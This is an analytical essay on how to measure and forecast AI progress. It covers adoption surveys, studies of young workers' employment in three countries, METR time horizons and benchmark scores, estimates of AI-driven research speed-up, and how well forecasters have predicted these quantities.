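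The same survey supports Narayanan and Kapoor. Only 31% of the firms that used generative AI had seen productivity gains, or about 21% of all the firms surveyed (0.67 × 0.31). Firms used it mainly in support functions, and 38% said a lack of uses was the main obstacle to using it more. Firms expected larger gains and a moderate reduction in jobs over the next three years.

Statistics Canada's first survey of workers' AI use had similar results. *StatCan's first AI workforce survey* (Friesen, 2026) reports that a quarter of users applied generative AI to almost none of their tasks, and that 56% of non-users said it didn't apply to their jobs. A forecasting question about "the share of workers who use AI" would count someone who asks a chatbot one question a month.

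A survey's wording can affect measured AI adoption more than progress in the technology does. Iscenko and Millet (2026) put adoption among large American businesses at only 12% in the third quarter of 2025. Half a year later, the figure for the largest French firms was 83%, even though Banque de France (2026) found, in a survey of firms in twelve euro-area countries, that French firms reported less AI use than their peers elsewhere. France can't have been that far ahead of the United States, so the surveys probably measured different things. A forecaster who expects adoption to reach half of all large firms by some year has to know which survey will be used to settle the question.

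AI companies publish their own usage data, which don't depend on people remembering how they used the tools. Anthropic's Economic Index matches requests to its model Claude with the tasks in O\*NET, the American occupational database, and labels each use as automation, where AI does the task for the person, or augmentation, where it helps the person do it. But the index covers only Anthropic's customers, so it can change because some of them move to a competitor. The March 2025 release included only Anthropic's consumer apps, while releases from September 2025 also included requests from other companies' software. A question based on the first version might therefore resolve on a quite different one.

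### Three countries, three answers on young workers

If AI is changing the economy, the effects might appear in employment before they appear in GDP. Economists have focused most on young people starting office careers. The three main studies of 2026 used different data and got different results.

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used US records from the payroll company ADP, covering 3.5 to 5 million workers a month, to follow employment in the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026. It ranked occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could help with. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the 40% of occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 11% after ChatGPT's release, while employment in the rest grew by about 10%. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the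 rest (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). There was no comparable gap among older workers, and total employment in the sample rose by 6%.

In *Generative AI*, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues studied permanent contracts in more than 1,500 occupations in France. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* reports that hiring of people aged 21 to 29 fell by 28% in the most exposed occupations between November 2022 and March 2026, and by 7.5% in the least exposed. That amounted to about 75,000 fewer permanent hires a year in the exposed occupations. But young people's departures from those jobs also fell, by 23%. Total employment at firms that used AI intensively did not differ significantly from that at other firms.

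In labor force survey data from 2006 to August 2026, Statistics Canada found "no broad evidence" that AI had substantially reduced hiring, according to CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026). Hiring of young people had fallen more in the occupations that AI affects least.

| | United States | France | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ages | 22 to 25 | 21 to 29 | 15 to 29 |
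| What the study measured | Number employed | Permanent hires | Hiring rate |
| Change in jobs more exposed to AI | −11% | −28% | 3.2% to 3.0%, a fall of 6% |
| Change in jobs less exposed to AI | +10% | −7.5% | 4.0% to 3.3%, a fall of 18% |

Differences in the data may explain part of the conflict. The ADP sample overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations relative to the American economy, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that the gap is smaller in national surveys. The Canadian figures include teenagers, many of whom work in shops and restaurants. Tahsin Mehdi, a co-author of the Canadian study, also said that American tariffs and sharp changes in immigration made AI's effect hard to isolate.

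Economists also disagree about the cause of the American gap. Iscenko and Millet, economists at Google, which sells AI, raise a serious objection. They argue that AI can't have started the decline because vacancies in exposed occupations peaked in the spring of 2022, before ChatGPT came out. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that by November 2022 exposed occupations had only returned to about their pre-pandemic position, and that the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked. They also found the declines concentrated where people use AI to automate tasks, which interest rates would not explain. However, the gap shrinks when they account for the education each occupation requires. They call their results descriptive and do not claim to have measured what AI caused.

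The evidence suggests it is fairly likely that AI has reduced hiring of young people in some office jobs, but unlikely that it has yet reduced total employment much. INSEE (2026), the French statistics office, reports that in both France and the United States employment in computer programming has fallen while the value the sector produces has risen, as one would expect if AI were raising productivity there. The French treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, 2026) is more cautious and concludes that studies can't yet determine the total effect.

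With data to July 2025, Brynjolfsson and colleagues' original method, which adjusted for shocks to individual firms, put the American gap at 13%. The simpler method they now prefer puts it at 15% for the same month. They had reasonable grounds for switching, but the switch would have turned the answer to a forecasting question with a 15% threshold from No to Yes.

### Confirmation after the fact

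Very high growth thresholds avoid much of this trouble. No ordinary recovery or change in interest rates could raise world output 30% above its previous peak, so nobody would need to prove that AI was the cause. Lower thresholds can give an earlier answer, but AI might not be the reason they are met. A war or a rebound from a deep recession, for example, might push American growth above 8.7%.

World output is also hard to manipulate. A company can train a model for a particular test or announce AGI when it likes, but it can't raise world output by 30%. National figures are easier to distort. Ireland's official GDP grew by about a quarter in 2015, largely because multinational companies moved patents and other assets to their Irish subsidiaries. A question about whether any country would grow by 20% could have resolved Yes that year for reasons unrelated to technology.

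Economic growth is closer to what most people care about than a pronoun test or a model car, but a question about growth can miss a catastrophe. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI may destroy humanity, has said he expects growth to stay at about 5% a year until a sudden catastrophe kills everyone. On that view, the question about 30% growth would never resolve Yes, and a low forecast would reflect how dangerous AI was.

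The more practical drawback is that these questions settle late. The latest Metaculus median puts the arrival of general AI in April 2030. If exceptional growth followed 4.2 years later, the median from a different group of forecasters, the first such year would be 2034, and governments would publish the figures in 2035. Adding the two medians is crude, but it suggests that a government waiting for confirmation would start to prepare about five years after the technology existed. Workers would have lost or changed jobs by then, and a retraining program that took three years to build would come too late for most of them.

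How much the wait matters depends on the decision. Sarma and colleagues argue that labor and education policy can follow economic statistics, because AI's effects on jobs and education take time to build up. They would base safety and security measures on what AI systems can do, since a dangerous capability can cause harm before many people use it.

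## Measuring capability on a scale: time horizons and the speed of AI research

A government that wants to act on AI capabilities has to measure them, but it doesn't necessarily need a date for AGI. It can follow an indicator, a quantity measured repeatedly, as central banks follow inflation. Forecasters can then predict the indicator's value on a given date. Nobody has to decide whether AGI has arrived, and forecasts score better the closer they are to the measured value. The best-known indicator of AI capability is the time horizon, which measures how long the tasks an AI system can complete would take a person.

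### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the time horizon measure in 2025. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) defined an AI model's time horizon as the time people typically take on tasks that the model completes with 50% success.

The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program checks each answer. METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average and asks them to finish each task as quickly as possible. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. If three engineers finish in 40, 60 and 90 minutes and a fourth gives up, the length is the cube root of 40 × 60 × 90, or 60 minutes.

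According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an AI agent then tries every task six times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write the curve as

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

where p is the chance of success, t is the task's length in human minutes, α is higher for more capable systems, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At p = 0.5 the left side is zero, so the time horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes.

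Suppose the fit gives α = 4.09 and β = 0.693. The horizon is then 2^5.9, or about 60 minutes. At this β, the odds of success halve whenever the length of the task doubles. The agent's odds are 4 to 1 (80%) on a 15-minute task, even on a one-hour task and 1 to 4 (20%) on a four-hour task. Its horizon at 80% reliability is only 15 minutes.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long an agent can work alone, since agents usually finish much faster. Nor does the agent have an even chance at each two-hour task. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always completed about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, never completed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR compares its two-hour tasks with what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, because someone who already knows a project would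 work faster.

### From one hour to 27

In March 2025, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the longest time horizon, at about one hour. On November 20, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The headline of Faisal (2026), *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, somewhat overstates this, since 27 hours is less than three and a half working days.

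The start and end points alone give a slower pace. Going from 1 to 27 takes 4.75 doublings, or one every 4.2 months over 20 months. The figures can differ because METR fits a trend to many models instead of joining two points, and because the two readings come from different tasks.

The choice of tasks greatly affects the estimated horizons of individual models. In January 2026, METR enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 and recalculated the horizons of 14 models. The table shows five of them, from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026).

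| Model | 170 tasks | 228 tasks | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | +7% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

Suppose a forecasting question had asked when a model would first reach a time horizon of three hours. The answer would be August 2025 on the larger set, with the release of GPT-5, and November 2025 on the smaller set, with the release of Claude Opus 4.5.

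Even a large error in measuring time horizons may shift the date a threshold is crossed by only a few months, because horizons rise so fast. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human task times could make horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. With horizons doubling every 3.6 months, an error that large moves the date by about 4.3 months. It would move the date by more than two years if horizons doubled every two years.

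The doubling time is steadier, changing by less than 10% in every variation ErnestScribbler tried. But it depends heavily on which years the trend covers. On METR's enlarged set, it is 196 days for models since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Starting from a horizon of 27 hours, the fastest of these trends would reach a working month of 167 hours in July 2027, and the slowest in April 2028.

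Equal multiples also don't represent equal progress. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, dropped METR's assumption that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty hardly rises between two and 30 minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Where longer tasks are hardly more difficult, a few extra failures can move the 50% point a long way, which is probably one reason GPT-4's horizon fell by more than half when the tasks changed. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that measured horizons have grown exponentially.

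### Running out of long tasks

METR needs tasks that an AI system fails in order to find the task length at which it fails half the time. Its enlarged set had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of them and used estimates for the rest. The uncertainty range for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

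That was the last point on the original chart, according to Nguyen and Fithian. A question based on the chart and due in September 2026 would have had no new reading to settle it, and one due in December would have had to be settled with a reading from different tasks. METR tried to be the kind of regular source that Metaculus asks for, but that became harder as AI improved.

Longer tasks are expensive to time. If four people attempt a 27-hour task, METR pays for about 108 hours of skilled work to get one data point, and some of the four may fail. A METR employee guessed in a March 2026 post, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, that horizons would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, but doubted that colleagues could build the tasks needed to show it. The guess was almost four times the horizon METR measured for public models in November. The doubt was better founded, since Faisal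 reports that most of the human times in the new set are also estimates.

Much valuable work also has no answer that a program can check, and METR has added some tasks of this kind. In one, AI models designed tests of AI for METR's own research, and staff graded the designs. METR judged none good enough to use, although it rated Claude Opus 5.5's work "borderline above the bar". A year earlier, every model's work had been clearly below it. Matt Putz of METR told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify". Verbal grades from a few staff members can show improvement, but nobody can convert them into hours or extend a trend line through them.

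### One test, two scores

Scores on a single test are simpler to read than time horizons, and they make tempting thresholds for forecasting questions. ARC-AGI-3, a test made up of unfamiliar games, shows the difficulty with using them. When it came out in March 2026, people could solve every game and the best AI models scored under 1%. In November, ARC Prize, which runs the test, verified a score of 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. On the standard setup, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*).

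If someone had asked in March whether any AI would score at least 90% on ARC-AGI-3 by the end of the year, the answer would be Yes with the adapted setup and No, so far, with the standard one. At a 75% threshold, the answer would be Yes with either setup, but with the standard one Anthropic's model would qualify and OpenAI's would not.

The standard score is better evidence of general ability, because developers have less chance to prepare the system for the kind of problem it will meet. But companies that sell AI products also build software around them, so the adapted score is better evidence of what people can get the model to do. A question writer would have to choose between the two scores in advance, which few would have thought to do in March, when every score was below 1%.

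Benchmarks also have a maximum score. ARC-AGI-3 was at first nearly useless for comparing models because they all failed it, but about eight months later it was nearly saturated. MMLU took several years to saturate.

Epoch AI combines many tests into its Epoch Capabilities Index to reduce its dependence on any one of them. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports overall scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. On software engineering alone, Fable leads by 167 to 164. Which model passes a threshold of 165 therefore depends on which version of the index a forecasting question names. The index also lacks natural units, so readers can't picture a difference of two points the way they can picture a task that takes a day.

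### Measuring the speed of AI research

AI companies can best see whether AI is speeding up AI research, as it would in an intelligence explosion, and some have begun to publish figures.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how well AI agents complete research tasks given to them by OpenAI staff. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents completed an estimated 23% without help in March 2026 and 46% in October. Success varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but, as Udinmwen (2026) notes in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, they failed about three quarters of the time at writing code for inference, the process of running a trained model for users.

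The overall success rate therefore depends on which tasks people give the agents. If researchers gave the same agents equal numbers of monitoring and coding tasks, the success rate would be 52%. With three monitoring tasks for every coding task it would be 65.5%, and with three coding tasks for every monitoring task it would be 38.5%. OpenAI had already noted in September that its agents were handling increasingly complex work. That would lower the success rate, so the rise from 23% to 46% may understate how much the agents improved.

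The September post, also titled *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026), announced that the company had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern" by that month. It defined this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition gives no success rate, so an agent could meet it whether it completes one in ten tasks of that length or nine in ten. OpenAI set and defined the goal, took the measurements and declared the result, so an outsider could forecast the announcement much more easily than the system's ability.

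A speed-up is difficult to measure even when outside researchers run the study. METR has studied how much AI affects software developers' productivity, which requires the developers to do some of their work without AI. METR (2026) reported in February that 30% to 50% of the developers had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. This left out the tasks on which AI helps most, so METR thought its estimate of the speed-up was probably too low.

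### METR's look inside Anthropic

Anthropic gave METR access to internal data and staff for a different kind of estimate. The public part compares how fast scores on a capabilities index rose before and after October 2025, and includes models that Anthropic had not released. If the index used to rise by 15 points a year and now rises by 29, for example, progress is about 1.9 times as fast. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that progress was roughly twice as fast as it was from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times.

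METR also guessed that perhaps 80% of the acceleration came from AI, with the rest presumably due to other causes such as more computing power. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI alone was making progress about 1.7 times as fast. (Two raised to the power 0.8 is 1.74.)

The range is wide, but it was enough to test some earlier expectations without waiting for AGI. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during the year. That forecast now looks too low, although its upper end is at the edge of METR's range.

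The main weakness is that outsiders can't check the best evidence. Anthropic redacted most of the material that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster. METR adds that much of this material had several plausible interpretations. The public graph can also be interpreted in more than one way. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user redrew it with different sets of models. A sudden jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by progress at 1.63 times the old rate, fitted the points quite well. Anthropic may therefore have gained a good deal from one unusually large model, as well as from AI's help with research, and the gain from the larger model would not necessarily repeat.

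### Thresholds come back when someone has to act

Readers soon turned METR's estimate back into an arrival date. Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project now all expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows AI down. Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They define the event as roughly the point at which a company would choose its AI researchers alone over the world's best human team without AI. No company is likely to face that choice, so a forecasting platform would have trouble settling a question based on this definition.

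Companies also need thresholds, because a safety policy has to specify when stricter rules start to apply. Anthropic's policy includes one for AI-accelerated progress, which either an observed or an expected speed-up can meet. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes, wrote after the assessment that Anthropic seemed to have crossed it already. On November 10, in a filing with the US securities regulator before a planned sale of shares, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and on "what we expect from future models", not on what it had observed from current ones.

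Cotra and Anthropic thus agreed that the policy applied but disagreed about whether the event had happened. One reason may be that acceleration can be measured in total or as only the part that AI causes. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, describes the threshold as the point where AI doubles the company's pace of progress. By that definition, METR's central estimate of total acceleration, about 2, reaches the threshold, while the estimate for AI's contribution, about 1.7, falls short. Both estimates are so uncertain that either could easily be on the other side.

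Including expectations in a safety rule is sensible, since a company that waits until it has measured a doubling will start its precautions late. But outsiders can't verify an expectation as they could a measurement, and a company could expect less when the consequences of crossing the threshold are inconvenient. Outside reviews help with this. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. One objection was that the report relied on a survey of staff AI use whose sample was too small and whose questions were too coarse to show much about the risk.

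Governments also need a clear threshold. Sarma and colleagues recommend concrete triggers for revising plans that assume slow progress, such as AI completing multiweek software projects by itself or substantially automating more than half of AI research. If "multiweek" means two working weeks, or 80 hours, METR's trend from 27 hours reaches it around May 2027 at 50% success. If the government wants 80% success, and success falls with task length as in the example of the one-hour horizon, the trend takes two more doublings to reach the threshold, in about December 2027. OpenAI's 46% does not show that the second trigger is close, because it is a success rate on tasks of a certain length that staff chose to delegate, not a share of all research.

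Sarma and colleagues also advise combining several imperfect signals to protect against relying on one faulty measure. But officials still have to agree in advance what they will do when, say, two of the four signals have crossed their thresholds.

### High scores and usable work

All these indicators are strongest in software, where a computer can check the results. METR found that horizons in other fields grew at similar rates but differed greatly in length, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. It also warns that its tasks are cleaner than real jobs, which involve other people and goals that no program can score.

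Data from inside the companies suggest that the difference is large. OpenAI's agents completed slightly under half of the two-to-four-hour tasks that staff gave them, which puts their 50% horizon on that work at roughly two to three hours, about a tenth of METR's 27 hours. The gap looks wider at 80% reliability, where Naam estimates that horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal ones and 41 times as long as Google's. Faisal gives Naam's internal figures as 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

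Part of the gap at 80% may come from tasks that no one could complete. Suppose 15% of the tasks at every length are impossible, because the data is missing or the idea is wrong. To reach 80% overall, an agent would have to complete 94% of the rest. For the agent with the one-hour horizon, this would lower the 80% horizon from 15 minutes to less than four, but the 50% horizon only from 60 minutes to 42. Naam acknowledges this objection, along with the possibility that Anthropic, which has published less, is far ahead of the companies he studied. The comparison also depends on estimated horizons for models that METR had not tested. The agents still seem less capable at work, but probably by less than a factor of 33.

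*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tests whether AI can do the jobs of Epoch AI's own staff. Hong, Burnham and Bye collected tasks that Epoch employees do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results by the standard they apply to people. They give three reasons why benchmark scores overstate AI's ability to do useful work. Test makers usually want to distinguish new models from older ones, not from people, they favor tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train their models for the test. In the first round, in October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65% of the available points each.

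In a second round in November, reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, and none met the standard for an employee on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's capabilities index. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They did better on narrower work, and two Claude models analyzed a data center as well as a contractor would.

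Epoch is one small organization whose staff did the grading, so its results may not carry over to a hospital or a bank. The test still shows a problem that the other indicators can miss. The best model's average rose from 65% to 82% in a few weeks, but the number of tasks Epoch could hand over to AI, accepting the result as it would an employee's, was zero both times if October's leaders also fell short on every task, as their scores suggest.

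## Many small dated questions in place of one

METR's time horizon and Epoch's work tests each track one aspect of AI. Forecasters can also track something as broad as AGI, without anyone having to decide whether it has arrived, by writing a set of narrow questions, each with a date at most a few years away and a named source to settle it. Metaculus suggests a small set of this kind for the decline of the United States, covering the country's GDP rank, reserve currency status and debt.

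Questions that resolve soon also help forecasters improve. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) points out that people who forecast many years ahead get few rounds of predicting, checking and correcting themselves. A forecaster with twenty questions due this year will know by January whether she has been expecting too much or too little of AI.

### What an answer is worth

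A long list of small questions is of little use if the answers would not change anyone's view of AGI. The value of a small question is how much, on average, a forecaster expects its answer to raise or lower her probability for the large one.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance that AI will be able to do most office work by the end of 2030, and is considering two questions that will be settled at the end of 2027. One is whether any AI will reach 95% on a test where the best model already scores 90%. The other is whether independent testers will find that AI agents can finish half of a set of month-long office projects to a standard that clients accept.

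| | Test score | Office projects |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of Yes | 90% | 30% |
| Her probability for the large question after Yes | 41% | 68% |
| Her probability for the large question after No | 31% | 28% |
| Average change | 1.8 points | 16.8 points |

In each column, the two later probabilities average 40% when she weights them by the chances of Yes and No. They must average 40%, because if she expected the answer to raise her forecast on average, she should have raised it already.

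Forecasters often square the changes, so that large ones count for more:

value = q(p₁ − p)² + (1 − q)(p₀ − p)²

Here p is her probability now, q is the chance of Yes, and p₁ and p₀ are her probabilities after Yes and after No. The result is how much she expects the answer to reduce the squared error of her forecast. It comes to 0.0009 for the test score and 0.0336 for the office projects, about 37 times as much. Her expected squared error is now 0.4 × 0.6, or 0.24, so even the better question removes only 14% of it. Adding questions helps less than it seems to, because one answer partly predicts another. If a second group of testers ran similar projects, she could mostly guess their result from the first group's.

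The method's weak point is that nobody can score the 68% and the 28%, because they are probabilities for a claim that the set of questions was meant to let everyone avoid settling. The forecaster can check that her numbers are consistent with one another, but if 68% should have been 50%, she may never find out.

### Asking experts what would change their minds

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, has tested a way to find valuable questions by building what it calls a conditional tree. An interviewer asks an expert which nearer event would most change the expert's probability for a distant outcome. The interviewer can then repeat the exercise for the branch where that event happens and the branch where it doesn't.

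In the institute's 2024 test, the distant outcome was human extinction caused by AI by 2100. Interviews with 21 AI experts and three superforecasters produced 75 questions, and eight superforecasters then estimated how much each answer would change their view. The average question due by 2030 was about nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Only eight people made these estimates, and none of them will learn before 2100 whether their conditional forecasts were good. But the result suggests that people choose platform questions for reasons other than how much they would learn from the answers.

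### The panel's first results

The institute also puts dated questions to its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which it started in 2025. The panel has several hundred specialists, including computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people who work in the AI industry. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions for comparison. Most of the questions concern quantities such as test scores, company revenue and the use of AI at work, though the panel's median date for AGI, 2050, gets more attention.

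Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, has compared some of its forecasts, and his own, with what happened.

| Quantity | Deadline | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | End of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Best score on FrontierMath | End of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | End of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
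| Time horizon at 80% success | End of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | End of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's two forecasts were higher than most people's, so the typical forecaster missed by more. Only the first question had reached its deadline by early December 2026. The others are still informative. A best score can't fall, so a forecast of the year-end record is too low as soon as a model beats it, though revenue could in principle fall back.

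Todd blames two mistakes for his low forecasts. He was unsure whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also treated low scores as if they rose by a fixed number of points at each step. If a score has just risen from 2% to 4%, adding two points at each step gives 12% after four more steps, while doubling it each time gives 64%.

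He and most other forecasters correctly expected that AI would not yet have had large effects on GDP or employment. A set of questions covering both capability and diffusion can show that people were wrong about one and right about the other, which a single question about when AGI will arrive can't do.

### Grading a scenario by its pace

A story about the future can also contain a set of small forecasts. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described how AI might develop from unreliable assistants in 2025 to superintelligence in 2027, and gave numbers where they could. They thought 2027 was the most likely year, but their median dates were somewhat later.

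For each quantity, the AI Futures Project estimates a pace, where 1 means reality is keeping up with the scenario and 0.5 means it is moving half as fast. For example, OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. In the scenario, valuations reached $500 billion by June. OpenAI's reached that level in October, after six months instead of two, which is a pace of about a third. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, at about $20 billion against a forecast of $18 billion.

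The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that, overall, progress was at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of that pace, that transition would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029.

The 65% figure depends on how the graders combined the predictions. Seven of the 15 concerned computing power, which had grown mostly on schedule. If every prediction counts equally, the mean pace is 75% and the median 84%. The graders instead combined the results by category, because they judge growth in computing power to be less informative about the timing of advanced AI than measures of capability. At 84%, the same calculation puts the change between about May 2027 and June 2028, a range that ends almost a year earlier than the one at 65%.

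In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%. Part of the change may come from the group dropping old predictions about benchmarks and computing power from the set. The group also doubted its measure of public attention to AI, a survey that showed no increase even though AI seemed much more prominent than a year before.

The estimated effect of AI on the speed of software research fell far short of the scenario. One of the graders explained on the blog Second Thoughts that the low grade came mostly from a revised estimate of how large the effect had been, and much less from how fast it had grown.

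In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated that the 1.7-times AI-driven speed-up they had derived from METR's assessment of Anthropic was five months *ahead* of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. The reversal presumably came in part from METR having seen data that the graders had not.

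The group's new forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 draws on several methods. Its simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to the middle of 2028, while its full model, restricted to runs that matched METR's estimate, gave a median of February 2027. The group also put a 35% to 65% chance on AI that can automate all white-collar work arriving before 2028. It said METR's report was the biggest single influence on these forecasts. Giving one measurement the most weight is reasonable if it bears most directly on the question, but it makes the forecasts depend heavily on METR's being right.

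### A clear event that forecasters missed

The Millennium Problems are seven famous mathematical questions, and in 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for the solution of each. Whether AI has solved one is a much clearer question than whether AGI has arrived. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one that year.

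OpenAI disclosed its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He had found the proof with the company's model Claude, and it was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

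Alexander does not quote the question's rules, and whether the forecast was wrong could depend on them. The Clay Institute requires a solution to appear in a recognized publication and then gain mathematicians' acceptance over at least two years. If the question required the institute's acceptance, no proof released in 2026 could have settled it as Yes that year, and 5% was too high. Alexander counts the forecast as a failure, so a proof was presumably enough. A careful question writer would also have specified how much human help was allowed, since Alpöge guided the approach until Claude overtook him near the end.

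If a proof was enough to resolve the question as yes, the 5% forecast was poor. It would score −332 under Metaculus's Baseline formula, compared with −74 for a forecast of 30%. Other forecasts were no better. Todd had put the chance at 7% by the end of 2027, and AI Impacts' 2024 survey, published in September 2026, gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a problem of this kind. Clear criteria made these forecasts easy to score, but not more accurate.

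### Whether the misses show a flaw

Alexander writes that forecasting techniques that work in other fields seem to fail for AI, but that some experts see no problem. Good forecasters should expect to be badly wrong some of the time, since an event with a 5% chance should happen about once in twenty tries.

A stronger argument for the experts is that AI forecasts tend to miss together. If a forecaster's medians for ten independent quantities are sound, the chance that all ten turn out too low is 1 in 1,024, so that result would be strong evidence of a flaw. But if all ten depend on the general pace of AI, and she gives a 15% chance to a pace so fast that every median is too low, then by her own forecast the chance of ten misses is at least 15%. Todd's long list of failures may contain only one or two independent surprises.

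This defense works for one bad year, but Alexander says that superforecasters have underestimated AI every year. If each year were an independent 15% surprise, three in a row would have a probability of about 0.3% (0.15³). *Hurdles* also gave a reason to expect this error before most of it happened. People who do well on short-term questions learn to assume that things will change more slowly than they think, which is usually right about politics but may be wrong about a technology that improves exponentially. The evidence therefore points to a real bias on AI among superforecasters, but not among all forecasters.

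Other groups have expected too much. In the 2025 AI Digest survey, which Epoch AI helped to analyze, respondents predicted a score of 88% by the end of the year on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs. The actual score was 81%. The same people underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by about half. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a small site that checks its verdicts with two AI models, had settled five of 11 well-known public forecasts by September 2026. One came true and four were too early, including Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site chooses the "loudest" predictions, so it mostly tests people who attract attention with high expectations.

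The ledger's grade for one of those four also repeats the familiar confusion of capability with employment. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years. The ledger marks this as a miss because the number of American radiologists rose from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023, but Hinton was talking at least partly about capability.

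A forecast that looks wrong can also look accurate a few months later. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast a time horizon of 24 hours at the end of the year, with a range of about 15 to 40 hours. By March, after a new model had reached about 12 hours, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecast felt much too conservative. METR's reading in November was up to 27 hours, close to her original number. METR had changed the tasks by then, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but it would be hard to call the January forecast bad.

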